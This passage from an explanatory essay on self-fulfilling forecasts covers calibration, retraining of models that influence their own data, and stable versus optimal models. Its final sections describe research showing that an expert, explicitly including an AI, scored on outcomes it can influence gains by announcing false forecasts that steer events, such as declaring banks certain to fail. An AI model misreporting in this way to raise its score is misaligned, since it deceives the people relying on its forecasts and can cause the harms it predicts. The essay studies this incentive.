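Elections have a similar problem because votes are whole numbers. The cosmologist John Barrow raised it in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, replying to the economist Steven Durlauf's review of his book *Impossibility*. Barrow argued that Simon's proof was invalid because Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things such as choices, but Durlauf thought this objection missed the point.

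Barrow is right that the theorem does not cover whole numbers, but a version of the crossing argument does. Suppose that raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than 100 votes. As the forecast rises from zero votes to all of them, either some forecast exactly matches its result, or the result goes from above the forecast to below it in a single step. The forecast errors just before and after that step add up to at most 101 votes, so one of them is at most 50. In an electorate of a million, that is 0.005 percent. Barrow's objection therefore matters when the election is extremely close, or when a small change in the forecast makes a great many people change their votes at once.

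A forecast of the chance that Smith wins avoids even this, as long as the chance changes gradually with the published forecast, because probabilities don't have to be whole numbers as vote counts do. Each voter may have a sharp threshold for switching, but if the forecaster doesn't know the thresholds, the chance of a win will usually change smoothly. The school is different because it applies one known threshold to everybody.

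The mathematician Karl Aubert distrusted this style of argument. In *Spurious Mathematical Modelling* (1984), he complained that there is no better way to impress or silence an academic colleague than to cite a deep theorem. His warning is fair for much of social science, but the proof for two candidates needs only a curve that crosses a line. The result also adds something to the fact that some published election forecasts have come true, because those forecasts could have been right by luck or because hardly anyone reacted to them.

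Some economic models that look well behaved have no correct forecast. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in an economy with many markets and uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Normal supply and demand therefore do not guarantee that the conditions of the 1954 proofs hold.

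### What the forecaster has to know

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, the forecaster must know every equation in the market and how much suppliers will believe the forecast, because each degree of belief has its own fixed point.

In the original wheat market, the price is 9 − e/2, and a forecast of $6 is correct if growers fully believe it. Suppose instead that last year's price was $4 and growers expect a price halfway between that and the forecast. If the forecaster publishes $6, growers expect $5 and the price turns out to be $6.50. The correct forecast is now $6.40. A forecaster who wrongly assumes that growers fully believe him publishes $6 and misses by 50 cents, even if he knows everything else about the market.

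A forecaster who is unsure how people will react to a forecast may do best to publish a number that is wrong on average. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) analyses forecasts that a policymaker acts on. Suppose inflation will end up 3 points above target if the central bank does nothing, and the bank is equally likely to ignore the published forecast or to lower inflation by the number of points the forecast is above target. If the forecast is 2 points above target, inflation will end up either 3 points or 1 point above, so the forecast is right on average. If the forecast is 1.8 points above target, inflation will end up either 3 or 1.2 points above, which averages 2.1. The lower forecast is biased, but its average squared error is 0.9 instead of 1, because the bank reacts to a smaller number and inflation is therefore less uncertain. *Forecasting with Feedback* finds that the best forecast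 would have no bias if the forecaster knew exactly how the bank would react.

In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, John Muth (1961) answered that markets may already have solved this problem. He defended rational expectations by arguing that if economic theory predicted much better than firms did, somebody could profit by speculating on its predictions or selling them to firms, until the advantage disappeared. Muth concluded that a public forecast in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense would have no substantial effect unless it contained inside information. Without such information, the forecast would change little because the market would already be at the fixed point.

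Muth wrote that economists did not assume enough rationality, whereas Simon thought they assumed too much. Most macroeconomists followed Muth. A search for "rational expectations" in the journal archive JSTOR found 509 items from the 1970s and 3,150 from the 1980s (Hoover and Young, 2013, *Rational Expectations*). But Muth's argument is about traders who can profit from correcting each other's mistakes, so it is much weaker for the school, where nobody makes money by noticing that a student's forecast is wrong.

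### Calibration without knowing the reaction

Perdomo drops the requirements that the response function be continuous and that the forecaster know it. Instead, the forecaster has to randomize and observe many outcomes.

Randomizing helps the school. Out of every 31 students in the group, the school randomly gives 10 a forecast of 59 percent and the other 21 a forecast of 60 percent. The students with the lower forecast get tutors, and 80 percent of them graduate, compared with 50 percent of the others. The average forecast and the overall graduation rate are both 59.7 percent.

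Anyone who checks the two numbers separately will find that both are badly wrong. Anyone who groups forecasts into bands, with 59 and 60 in the same band, will find nothing wrong. The calibration algorithms that Perdomo uses give guarantees for tests of the second sort, whose verdict changes only gradually as the forecast changes. His forecasts are therefore calibrated to a limited resolution, and an inspector with a sharp enough test could still catch them out. (The students might also object that a random point on a forecast decided who got a tutor.)

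To find such forecasts, Perdomo borrows from research on online calibration, where an algorithm makes a series of forecasts and learns from each result. Researchers had already designed these algorithms to handle an opponent who sees each forecast and then picks the outcome that most damages the forecaster's record. People who react to forecasts in a fixed way are an easier opponent, so the algorithms' guarantees still hold.

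One of these algorithms, K29, adds up its past errors, giving more weight to errors on similar cases with similar forecasts. Suppose students with forecasts near 55 percent graduated more often than forecast, and students with forecasts near 65 percent graduated less often. The weighted total is then positive at 55 and negative at 65, and the algorithm searches between them for a forecast at which the total is zero. The weights change gradually with the forecast, so the total must pass through zero somewhere between the two.

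K29 uses Simon's 1954 crossing argument, but applies it to the algorithm's own calculations instead of to voters' reactions. Simon had to assume that those reactions were continuous, whereas K29's designers can make the calculations continuous themselves.

After training on n cases, Perdomo's forecaster keeps all n forecasting rules it has used and picks one at random for each new case. Its calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many cases. A hospital that forecasts readmissions within a month can collect those cases quickly, but anyone forecasting ten-year outcomes has to wait ten years for the first result.

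### Calibrated and useless

Perdomo also shows that calibration can have little value. In his example, the true probability is one point above any forecast of 50 percent or lower and one point below any higher forecast, so no single forecast is correct. But a forecaster who switches at random between 50 percent and a very slightly higher number can come as close as desired to passing every bounded test that changes gradually with the forecast.

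The event then happens about half the time, and the forecasts explain none of the variance in whether it happens. Their average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible for any forecast in this example. If a forecaster always says 0 percent, the event happens 1 percent of the time. That forecast is always one percentage point too low, but its average squared error is only 0.01. Always saying 100 percent gives the same error and makes the event happen 99 percent of the time.

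The bank example has a milder version of the same problem. Its three fixed points are all perfectly calibrated, but the average squared error is 0.24 at 60 percent and 0.09 at both 10 and 90 percent. The middle forecast therefore scores worse than the other two, but the score is the same for a world with few bank runs as for a world with many.

Checking a calibrated forecaster against the data may not reveal any of this. Perdomo proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a forecaster that passes the right set of calibration tests is performatively stable, meaning that no other forecaster in a chosen comparison group would have scored better on the data that resulted from using it. Someone looking at those data could easily conclude that the forecaster had predicted events well without affecting them.

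Morgenstern was wrong to think that wide acceptance makes a forecast fail, but when forecasts change outcomes, an accurate record need not be evidence that the forecaster understands the economy. If 90 percent of the banks that a newspaper gives a 90 percent chance of failing do fail, the newspaper may have recognized weak banks or may have weakened sound ones. Finding out which would require publishing different forecasts for similar banks and comparing how many failed, and regulators are unlikely to allow that.

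## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has influenced

When a bank's credit model starts making more mistakes, the bank usually retrains it on recent data. But those data come from customers who reacted to the old model. They may react differently to the new one, and then the bank has to retrain again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) founded the machine-learning branch of the subject with *Performative Prediction*. They concluded that this process ends if the model's influence on the data is weak enough. Several papers from 2026 study cases where the influence is strong.

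### Stable and optimal models

A model's parameters, written θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally look for the θ with the lowest average loss, or error, on data from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed source with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that people produce once model θ is in use. The map plays the same role for a whole model as the response function does for a single forecast. It also covers changes in the people themselves, for example when loan applicants pay off a credit card because they know the bank's model uses card debt.

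A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice in the performative risk, changing the model changes both its forecasts and the data used to score them. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models. A model is performatively stable if no other model would predict the data it produces better than it does, so retraining it on those data returns the same model.

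The paper's main example is a biased coin. Each coin has a mark x, which is either 1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θx. The true probability is

0.5 + μx + εθx,

where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the model's influence. Let both be 0.2. For coins marked 1, the response function is then f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p, so the slope α is also 0.2. The loss is the squared error, which is the quadratic score without its minus sign.

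| Model | θ | Forecast for x = 1 | True probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

A developer who studies the coins before anyone forecasts them sees 70 percent heads and chooses θ = 0.2. Using that model raises the true probability to 74 percent, so the forecast is too low. The stable model is exactly right. The optimal model is 6.7 percentage points too high, which adds 0.0044 to its loss, but the exaggeration pushes the coin further from an even toss. The part of the loss that comes from the coin's own uncertainty falls by 0.0086, so the wrong forecast wins overall. (Coins marked −1 are a mirror image and have the same losses.)

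In general, the stable model is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε), so they differ whenever the model has any influence. Retraining leads to the stable model because it scores every candidate on data influenced by the previous model, so a candidate's score doesn't improve if using it would make the coin more predictable. For this reason, some researchers want AI forecasters to aim for stability.

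Stability is also easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a developer can confirm that a model is stable by retraining it once on its own data. To confirm that it is optimal, the developer has to know how well every other model would do on the data that model would produce, including models nobody has used. They also note that in the basic framework, people react to each model as if it were the first. Later versions of the theory let people respond gradually.

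### Why retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues call the retraining process repeated risk minimization. The developer deploys a model, collects data, finds the model with the lowest average loss on those data, deploys that one, and repeats the process. For the coin, each new θ is 0.2 plus 0.2 times the old one. Starting from 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496. Each round shrinks the distance to the stable value of 0.25 to a fifth of what it was.

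Their theorem gives a general condition for this in terms of three numbers. The first is the sensitivity ε: if the model's parameters change by a distance d, the data shift by at most εd. This shift is measured by the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other if both were heaps of earth. The second, the smoothness β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves or the parameters change. The third, γ, is the least curvature the loss has anywhere. Higher curvature makes the lowest point of the loss harder to shift.

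If ε is less than γ/β, exactly one stable model exists, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. To see why, take two models whose parameters are a distance d apart.

1. The data they produce differ by at most εd.
2. The slope of the average loss therefore differs by at most βεd between the two sets of data.
3. If the curvature is at least γ, a change of that size in the slope moves the lowest point by at most βεd/γ.

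After retraining, the two models are therefore at most ρd apart, where ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is less than 1, each round brings any two models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that they all converge to the same model. In the coin example, only the outcomes move, β and γ are both 2, and ρ is 0.2.

The theorem holds for any ρ below 1, but convergence can be much slower when ρ is close to 1. At 0.2, three rounds of retraining are enough to cut the distance to the stable model by a factor of 100. At 0.9 it can take 44 rounds, and at 0.99 it can take 459, which is about 38 years for a bank that retrains once a month.

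Retraining can fail if any of the conditions does not hold. Suppose the loss is θ times the outcome, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is ε times the θ in use. This loss has no curvature in θ, so the best θ is −1 if the outcome is even slightly positive and 1 if it is even slightly negative. Retraining therefore makes θ jump between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

Retraining can also fail to settle if people's reactions change abruptly with the forecast. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is 0.5 or more, and 1 whenever it is lower. A developer who starts with a forecast of 1 sees only zeros and switches to 0, then sees only ones and switches back. The squared error is 1 every time, the worst possible. A constant forecast of 0.5 is optimal, with an error of 0.25, but it is not stable because it produces only zeros, and retraining on them would move the forecast to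 0.

When retraining settles, Perdomo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting model can be from the best one. Every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. For the coin, the limit is 0.2 and the actual distance is 0.083.

A simulation tested the theory on a credit-scoring data set with ten features for each of 18,357 people, about 45 percent of whom had defaulted on a loan. In the simulation, loan applicants know the model and adjust three of the features to look safer: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real estate loans they have. The parameter ε sets how much they adjust them. The adjustments do not affect whether applicants default, so the model influences only the features it uses. The model settled within a few rounds of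 retraining when ε was small and never settled when ε was too large. In a version with only two features, a large ε made the model swing back and forth.

The theorem covered only one of the settings the researchers tried, ε = 0.01. At that setting, applicants shift a feature with a weight of 1 in the model by only a hundredth of a standard deviation. But a model can settle even when the theorems don't guarantee it. A slower method, which takes one small step per round instead of retraining fully, also settled at small values of ε, although none of them met the condition in its own theorem. The data describe real people, but the researchers made up their reactions, so the simulation tests the mathematics and not how applicants behave.

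### When the influence is strong

In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the assumption that a model's influence is weak and smooth "patently false in practice". Reactions to predictions often change abruptly at a threshold, such as the one the school used for tutoring or those doctors use to decide whom to treat. Even when the influence is smooth, it can be strong.

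In the smooth case, a stable model exists however strong the influence, provided the loss is convex (bowl-shaped or flat) and the parameters have limits. This resembles the existence proofs of 1954. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the stable model can be extremely hard. Once ρ is slightly above 1, the problem is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but no known fast method solves all of them. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters. If the developer wants a more exact answer, the problem becomes hard at values of ρ closer to 1.

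The proof builds a hard problem into the way people react to a model. Take a rule T that turns any set of parameters into another, and suppose its fixed point is hard to find. When the developer deploys a model with parameters θ, people react so that their data lie one percent of the way from θ to T(θ). The best model for those data matches them exactly, so a stable model must be a fixed point of T. Because the data are mostly a copy of θ, ρ is barely above 1.

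This result applies to the worst case, and real customers may not respond in the ways that make the problem hard. If a model has only one parameter and the data respond smoothly, a developer can find a stable value by repeatedly halving the search range. But the result does rule out a better retraining method that always works. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that any method that learns only by retraining needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

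Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the problem by letting the developer keep many models and pick one at random for each case. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

To find a stable mixture, they use "no-regret" algorithms. An algorithm's regret is its total loss over many rounds minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round approaches zero whatever the data are, even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the data. Gradient descent, the standard way to train models, is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is convex and the steps shrink at the right rate.

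The rest of the argument is short. The developer runs the algorithm for some number of rounds and then mixes all the models it produced in equal shares. Apart from chance, the mixture produces the same data that the algorithm saw during those rounds. So the most that any single model could improve on the mixture is the average regret, which is close to zero. It makes no difference how people react, because the guarantee, like the one behind Perdomo's calibration method, holds even against a hostile opponent. (Perdomo's method covers only predictions that change outcomes, while this result also allows them to change people's features.)

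In the example with the jump, the developer can get such a mixture by retraining on all the data so far instead of only the latest round. Starting from 1, the forecasts are then 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and so on, approaching 0.5. About half of the outcomes are zeros and the rest are ones, so no constant forecast would do much better on those outcomes. The average loss approaches 0.25, the lowest possible for any single forecast here, though Farina and Perdomo note that stable mixtures are not optimal in general. Someone who knew the rule could predict every outcome from the preceding forecast.

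The same method works when several institutions influence the same data, as navigation apps do when they send drivers down the same roads. Earlier theory required the squares of the institutions' ρ values to add up to less than 1. Three apps with a ρ of 0.5 each meet this condition, but four do not. With no-regret algorithms, the number of apps does not matter.

The main burden is the number of models the developer has to try on real people. A social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. With the original method, halving the remaining error multiplies the total number of releases by two to four, depending on the loss. In their later paper, Farina and Perdomo found a method for convex losses that adds only a roughly fixed number of releases per halving, in proportion to the number of parameters. They also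 proved that, when high accuracy is the goal, no method can do much better in the worst case. The new method is a great improvement for a model with ten parameters but helps less for one with millions.

The later paper also links mixtures to the original theory by showing that, if ρ is 1 or less, averaging the parameters of all the models in such a mixture gives a single stable model. This works even when ρ is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can cycle without converging.

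### Signals the model cannot change

Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining can correct a model's errors even when the model strongly influences the outcome, if part of the outcome does not depend on the model. Suppose a video site predicts how many minutes people will watch each video, and features videos with high predictions more prominently. The actual watch time is 0.1 times the video's quality plus 0.9 times the prediction. Video A has a quality of 10 and video B a quality of 5, but the first model predicts 0 minutes for A and 10 for B. Each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error. After 11 rounds the prediction for A is higher than the prediction for B, and the predictions eventually settle at 10 minutes for A and 5 for B.

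If watch time includes twice the prediction instead of 0.9 times it, the predictions roughly double every round and never settle. Hardt's remedy is regularization, which here means a penalty on large predictions. Developers normally use it to keep a model from fitting noise. With a large enough penalty, the predictions might settle at 0.33 minutes for A and 0.17 for B. The videos are in the right order, but people actually watch each one five times as long as predicted. This may be good enough for ranking videos, but it would be useless for a bank that needs actual default probabilities to set interest rates. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that more regularization can remove the equilibria a developer cares about.

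The model can even rank videos in the wrong order if it influences some more than others. Suppose each predicted minute adds 0.9 minutes to the actual watch time for B but only 0.5 minutes for A. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 5 minutes for B and 2 for A, and both are accurate. Nothing in the site's data would show that A is the better video.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that learn partly from text that earlier models wrote. If 10 percent of each new training set is real text and 90 percent comes from the latest model, the difference between the model and the real text shrinks by a tenth each round. If developers instead keep all the old data and add new data in the same proportions, halving the difference takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. This calculation assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so it leaves out "model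 collapse", in which models trained on generated text gradually stop producing rarer kinds of text.

### Learning from people who have already reacted

So far we have assumed that the developer can see how everyone reacts to the model. In practice, companies and agencies often test a model on a small group first. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how much developers can learn from such a test about everyone else.

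A navigation app might test a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it in the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers behave in ways that make the predictions come true, while drivers elsewhere behave in ways that make them false. The model would then be very accurate during the test and very inaccurate after the release. Retraining on data from the test drivers makes this worse, because the model adapts further to people who are confirming its predictions.

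Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how large the difference can be, and these limits grow with the share of people in the test whose data change in response to the predictions. A bigger test does not help if the same share of people react. The researchers call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. For example, a job centre that uses a model to decide who gets training wants to change as many people's prospects as it can, but the more people it helps, the less reliable its data become for predicting how future clients will do.

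They illustrate this with German employment records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3 percent. They calculate with 95 percent confidence that a model's loss on the wider population is at most 0.3 higher than its loss on the retraining data. An increase of 0.3 would be large, since a model that always predicts 50 percent has a loss of 0.69 on this scale. Only 0.01 of the 0.3 comes from the limited sample size, and the rest comes from the 3 percent who changed.

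The actual difference could be far smaller, because the limit covers the worst case. The researchers also had no records of past predictions, so they could not show that anyone changed because of one, yet their calculation treats every change as a reaction to a prediction. They present the exercise as an illustration, and it shows that a small share of people who react can matter much more than sampling error in a guarantee of this kind.

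They advise using the first model for the wider release, because it was trained on data from people who had not yet reacted, and using the later test data to estimate how strongly people react. This is compatible with the advice to keep retraining until the model settles, because that advice assumes fresh data from everyone the model affects, and a company in the middle of a test has data only from its test users.

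### A stable model can be a bad one

A model is stable if no other model performs better on the data that the stable model itself produced. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) compare a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, whose ideas sound right there but may not be reasonable elsewhere. They prove that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model, even when retraining converges to it smoothly.

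Their proof uses an abstract formula, but a music service can illustrate it. The service gives a genre a prominence between 0 and 1, and listeners' taste for the genre becomes 0.8 times its prominence. The service's payoff is prominence times taste, minus half the square of the prominence. For any fixed level of taste, the best prominence is equal to the taste. At full prominence, taste is 0.8 and the payoff is 0.3. The service then retrains on the new data and lowers the prominence to 0.8, so taste falls to 0.64 and the payoff to 0.19. It retrains again and lowers the prominence to 0.64, and the payoff falls to 0.12. Each time, the service chooses the best prominence for the latest data, but taste then falls and leaves it with a lower payoff than before. Eventually the genre disappears and the payoff is zero, the lowest in the range.

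Here ρ is 0.8, so the convergence theorem applies. The limit on the distance between stable and optimal models is 1.6, which is uninformative because the prominence can vary only between 0 and 1. Miller and colleagues found that, under some further conditions, the performative risk is bowl-shaped when ρ is at most 0.5. A developer can then find the optimal model by trying small changes and keeping those that help. When ρ is between 0.5 and 1, retraining still converges, but possibly to the worst model.

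To do better, the developer has to learn how people react. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution map from several deployments, then choosing the model that does best under that estimate. If the reaction is linear, Hardt shows that the developer can calculate its slope from two rounds of retraining. For the coin, θ went from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.24. The second step was a fifth of the first, so the influence is 0.2. Knowing this, the developer can go straight to the stable model at 0.25, or to the optimal model at 0.333, which makes exaggerated forecasts.

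A lower loss also does not necessarily make people better off, and the bank-run forecasts of 10 and 90 percent had the same loss. Perdomo notes that developers can choose a loss that rewards good outcomes directly. For the bank whose chance of failure is 0.2 + 0.5p, a loss that counts only failures would make 0 percent the best forecast. That forecast would be false, since the bank's true chance of failing would be 20 percent, but this is half the chance under the accurate forecast of 40 percent.

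## The view that scoring a forecaster on outcomes rewards steering them

With the biased coin, a false forecast scored better than an honest one because it made the coin easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues studied an expert, human or AI, who knows the response function and picks the forecast with the highest expected score, taking into account the forecast's effect on the outcome. They found that such an expert usually gains by misreporting under any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which only an honest forecast maximizes the expected score when forecasts don't affect outcomes. The expert gains by steering, which means choosing a forecast partly for what it will bring about.

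### Why certainty pays

An honest forecaster's average quadratic score is lowest when the true probability is 50 percent and rises to its highest as the probability approaches 0 or 100 percent.

Every strictly proper score produces a curve that bends upwards like this. A forecast of 60 percent, for example, scores −0.16 if the event happens and −0.36 if it doesn't, so its average score rises along a straight line from −0.36 to −0.16 as the true probability rises from 0 to 100 percent. Every other forecast has its own straight line. Because the honest forecast has the highest average score at every probability, the curve of honest scores lies above all these lines and touches each one only where the forecast equals the true probability. The lines are therefore tangents to the curve, and a curve that lies above all its tangents is convex, meaning it bends upwards everywhere.

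Oesterheld and colleagues write this as a formula, using a theorem by the statisticians Gneiting and Raftery. Let G(p) be the average score for an honest forecast of p, and G′(p) the slope of the curve at that point. A forecaster who announces p when the true probability is q then averages

G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

Any strictly convex curve G defines a strictly proper score in this way. Such a curve is always highest at one of its ends, where the outcome is certain. A forecaster with influence can move along the curve by changing the true probability, which a forecaster without influence has to take as given.

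Many of these results first appeared in a blog post, Treutlein and Hudson's *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022). One reader asked in the comments whether a score could reward honesty equally at every probability, which would remove the reward for certainty. It could, but then G would be flat, all its tangents would be the same line, and every forecast would get the same score, honest or not. A score rewards honesty only if G is curved, and that curve also rewards certainty.

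### The best forecast under the quadratic score

Suppose 60 percent is the only honest forecast of a run on a bank, and the forecaster's influence α is 0.4. Raising the forecast by ten percentage points then raises the true probability by four. The expected score is minus the sum of two penalties, one for the forecast's error and one for the uncertainty of the outcome.

| Forecast | True probability | Error penalty | Uncertainty penalty | Expected score |
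|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 0.0036 | 0.2464 | −0.250 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.2400 | −0.240 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.0036 | 0.2304 | −0.234 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.0144 | 0.2176 | −0.232 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.0324 | 0.2016 | −0.234 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.0576 | 0.1824 | −0.240 |

A forecast of 80 percent scores best, although the true probability is then only 68 percent. A small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the error penalty, which grows with the square of the error, but it lowers the uncertainty penalty by more. Even a forecast of 100 percent, which is wrong by 24 percentage points, scores as well as the honest forecast.

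To find the best forecast in general, write the forecast as ½ + x and the fixed point as ½ + d. The true probability is then ½ + (1 − α)d + αx, and the expected score works out as

−¼ + 2(1 − α)dx − (1 − 2α)x².

If α is below ½, this has a single peak, and the best forecast is

½ + d(1 − α)/(1 − 2α), capped at 0 and 1.

Here d is 0.1 and α is 0.4, which gives ½ + 0.06/0.2, or 80 percent. (The formula also gives the 83.3 percent forecast for the biased coin.)

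*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains the incentive by comparing a forecaster to a trader. Suppose a market sells contracts that pay $1 if the bank has a run, and the price starts at 50 cents and rises by a cent for every two contracts sold. A trader who can't influence whether the run happens, and who believes it is 60 percent likely, stops buying at 60 cents, so the final price reveals the trader's belief. By then the trader owns 20 contracts.

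Now suppose that each extra cent on the price raises the chance of a run by 0.4 points. The next two contracts cost slightly more than they are worth, so the trader loses about a cent on them, but the 20 contracts already bought gain 8 cents in total, so the trader keeps buying. At 80 cents, the trader owns 60 contracts and the chance of a run is 68 percent. Buying two more would lose 24 cents on those two and add 24 cents to the value of the other 60, so the trader stops. The quadratic score gives a forecaster the same incentives as this market gives a trader.

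If the slope α is ½ or more, the best-scoring forecast is always 0 or 100 percent. The bank whose chance of failure is 0.2 + 0.5p has a fixed point of 40 percent, but the best-scoring forecast is 0 percent, which lowers its chance of failure to 20 percent. Under the same scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast for a bank with the same slope and a fixed point of 60 percent is 100 percent, which raises its chance of failure to 80 percent.

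When the fixed point is near 0 or 100 percent, a forecaster needs much less influence for an extreme forecast to score best. With a fixed point of 90 percent, an α of one-sixth is enough to give a forecast of 100 percent the best expected score, though the true probability is then about 92 percent.

The formula also works when people react against a forecast. If α is −0.4 and the fixed point is still 60 percent, the best forecast is 57.8 percent, which raises the true probability to 60.9 percent. A health agency whose warnings people act on would score best by slightly understating the risk of an epidemic, because this makes the epidemic more likely. The error is only 3 points, compared with 12 when α is 0.4. Steering improves the score less here because the forecaster can push the outcome in one direction only by moving the forecast in the other.

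The reader who asked about a flat score also suggested that the reward for exaggeration might explain why people tend to be overconfident. If confidence raises the chance of success, the most rewarding level of confidence is higher than the facts justify. This is plausible, but the comment gives no evidence for it.

### How large the errors are

For any smooth, strictly proper score, the best forecast obeys a simple rule if it is strictly between 0 and 100 percent:

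forecast − true probability = α × G′/G″

Here α is the slope of the response function at the forecast, and G″ measures how sharply the honest-score curve bends there. For the quadratic score, G′/G″ is the distance of the forecast from 50 percent. In the bank example that distance is 0.3, and 0.4 times 0.3 gives the 12-point error.

An honest forecast has no error, so it can be the best one only if the forecaster has no influence at that point or the curve is at its lowest point there, and either would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a smooth response function drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the chance that the best forecast is an honest one strictly between 0 and 100 percent is zero. The error can still be small. Under the quadratic score it is at most α/2, so a forecaster with an influence α of 0.001 would be wrong by at most a twentieth of a percentage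 point.

The logarithmic score allows smaller errors, of at most about 0.22α. In the bank example, the forecast that scores best is about 73 percent, while the true probability is 65 percent. The score never rewards a forecast of 100 percent unless the event becomes certain, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite. This is relevant to language models, which developers train with this score.

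If α is below 1 everywhere, the distance from the best forecast to the fixed point is at most the error divided by 1 − α. When α is close to 1, this limit allows a large distance even if the error is small. Suppose the true probability is 2.4 percent after a forecast of zero, rises by 0.97 points for every point added to the forecast, and stays at 80 percent for all forecasts above 80. The only honest forecast is the fixed point, 80 percent, which has an expected quadratic score of −0.16. The best forecast is zero, which scores −0.024. It is 80 points from the fixed point but only 2.4 points from the true probability. A developer who checked that the fixed point was acceptable would not have checked the 2.4 percent probability that the best forecast produces.

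Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and the quadratic score. For each run, they randomly chose what the true probabilities would be if the expert were certain of each outcome. For less certain forecasts, they averaged these, weighted by the forecast's probabilities. Of 1,000 runs, 948 finished within two minutes. The highest-scoring forecast was on average a straight-line distance of 0.100 from the true probabilities and 0.152 from the fixed point, measured across all five probabilities. An error of 0.100 is about the same as putting one outcome 7 percentage points too high and another 7 points too low. A quarter of the errors were below 0.042 and a quarter were above 0.138.

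The error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from an even five-way split (0.41) than with the expert's influence (0.31).

These averages come from experts with a lot of influence. Their average influence, inferred from the line the researchers fitted to the data, was about 0.56 in the direction where the forecast had most effect. A central bank's inflation forecast might have that much influence, but most forecasts probably have far less. The simulations show that large errors are common when influence is large, but they don't estimate how inaccurate real forecasters are.

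### Scores designed to keep forecasts honest

Since the error is α × G′/G″, choosing a curve that bends sharply relative to its slope should reduce it. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with an exponential score, for which G(p) = e^(Kp)/K and G′/G″ is 1/K at every probability. With K = 40, the best forecast for the bank is 61.7 percent and the true probability is 60.7 percent. A larger K would reduce the error further.

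The drawback is extremely uneven stakes. With K = 40, the score penalizes a small error about 485 million times as heavily when the true probability is 75 percent as when it is 25 percent. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake on one forecast and a few cents on the next. An AI trained this way might learn to forecast accurately only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score that guarantees small errors has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Chan had earlier found a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation, but only for yes-or-no outcomes and particular kinds of response function.

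With three or more outcomes, even uneven stakes do not prevent misreporting. With three, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, as in the three-candidate election, and the average score for an honest forecast can be pictured as the height of a hill above each point. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function under which moving the forecast sideways along the hill moves the true probabilities uphill. The sideways error lowers the score only slightly, because the ground is nearly level in that direction, and the expert gains from the climb. A steeper hill increases both the penalty and the gain. With two outcomes, the forecasts lie on a line, so there is no sideways direction in which to misreport.

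This proof shows that no score can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function with a given amount of influence. But the errors it guarantees are tiny, only about 0.013 times the slope for an expert with little influence. The theorem therefore does not rule out a score that is good enough in practice, though nobody has yet found one for three or more outcomes.

### Choosing among honest forecasts

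Requiring honest forecasts would not remove the incentive to steer if more than one forecast would be honest. In the bank-run example with three fixed points, honest forecasts of 10 and 90 percent both have an expected quadratic score of −0.09, so the expert would be indifferent between few bank runs and many.

If the expert doesn't have to be honest, the tie disappears. The highest-scoring forecast is then 100 percent, which makes the true probability 94.6 percent and scores −0.054. The best low forecast, about 3 percent, scores −0.078. An expert maximizing its score would therefore announce that every such bank is certain to have a run, and about 95 in every 100 would have one.

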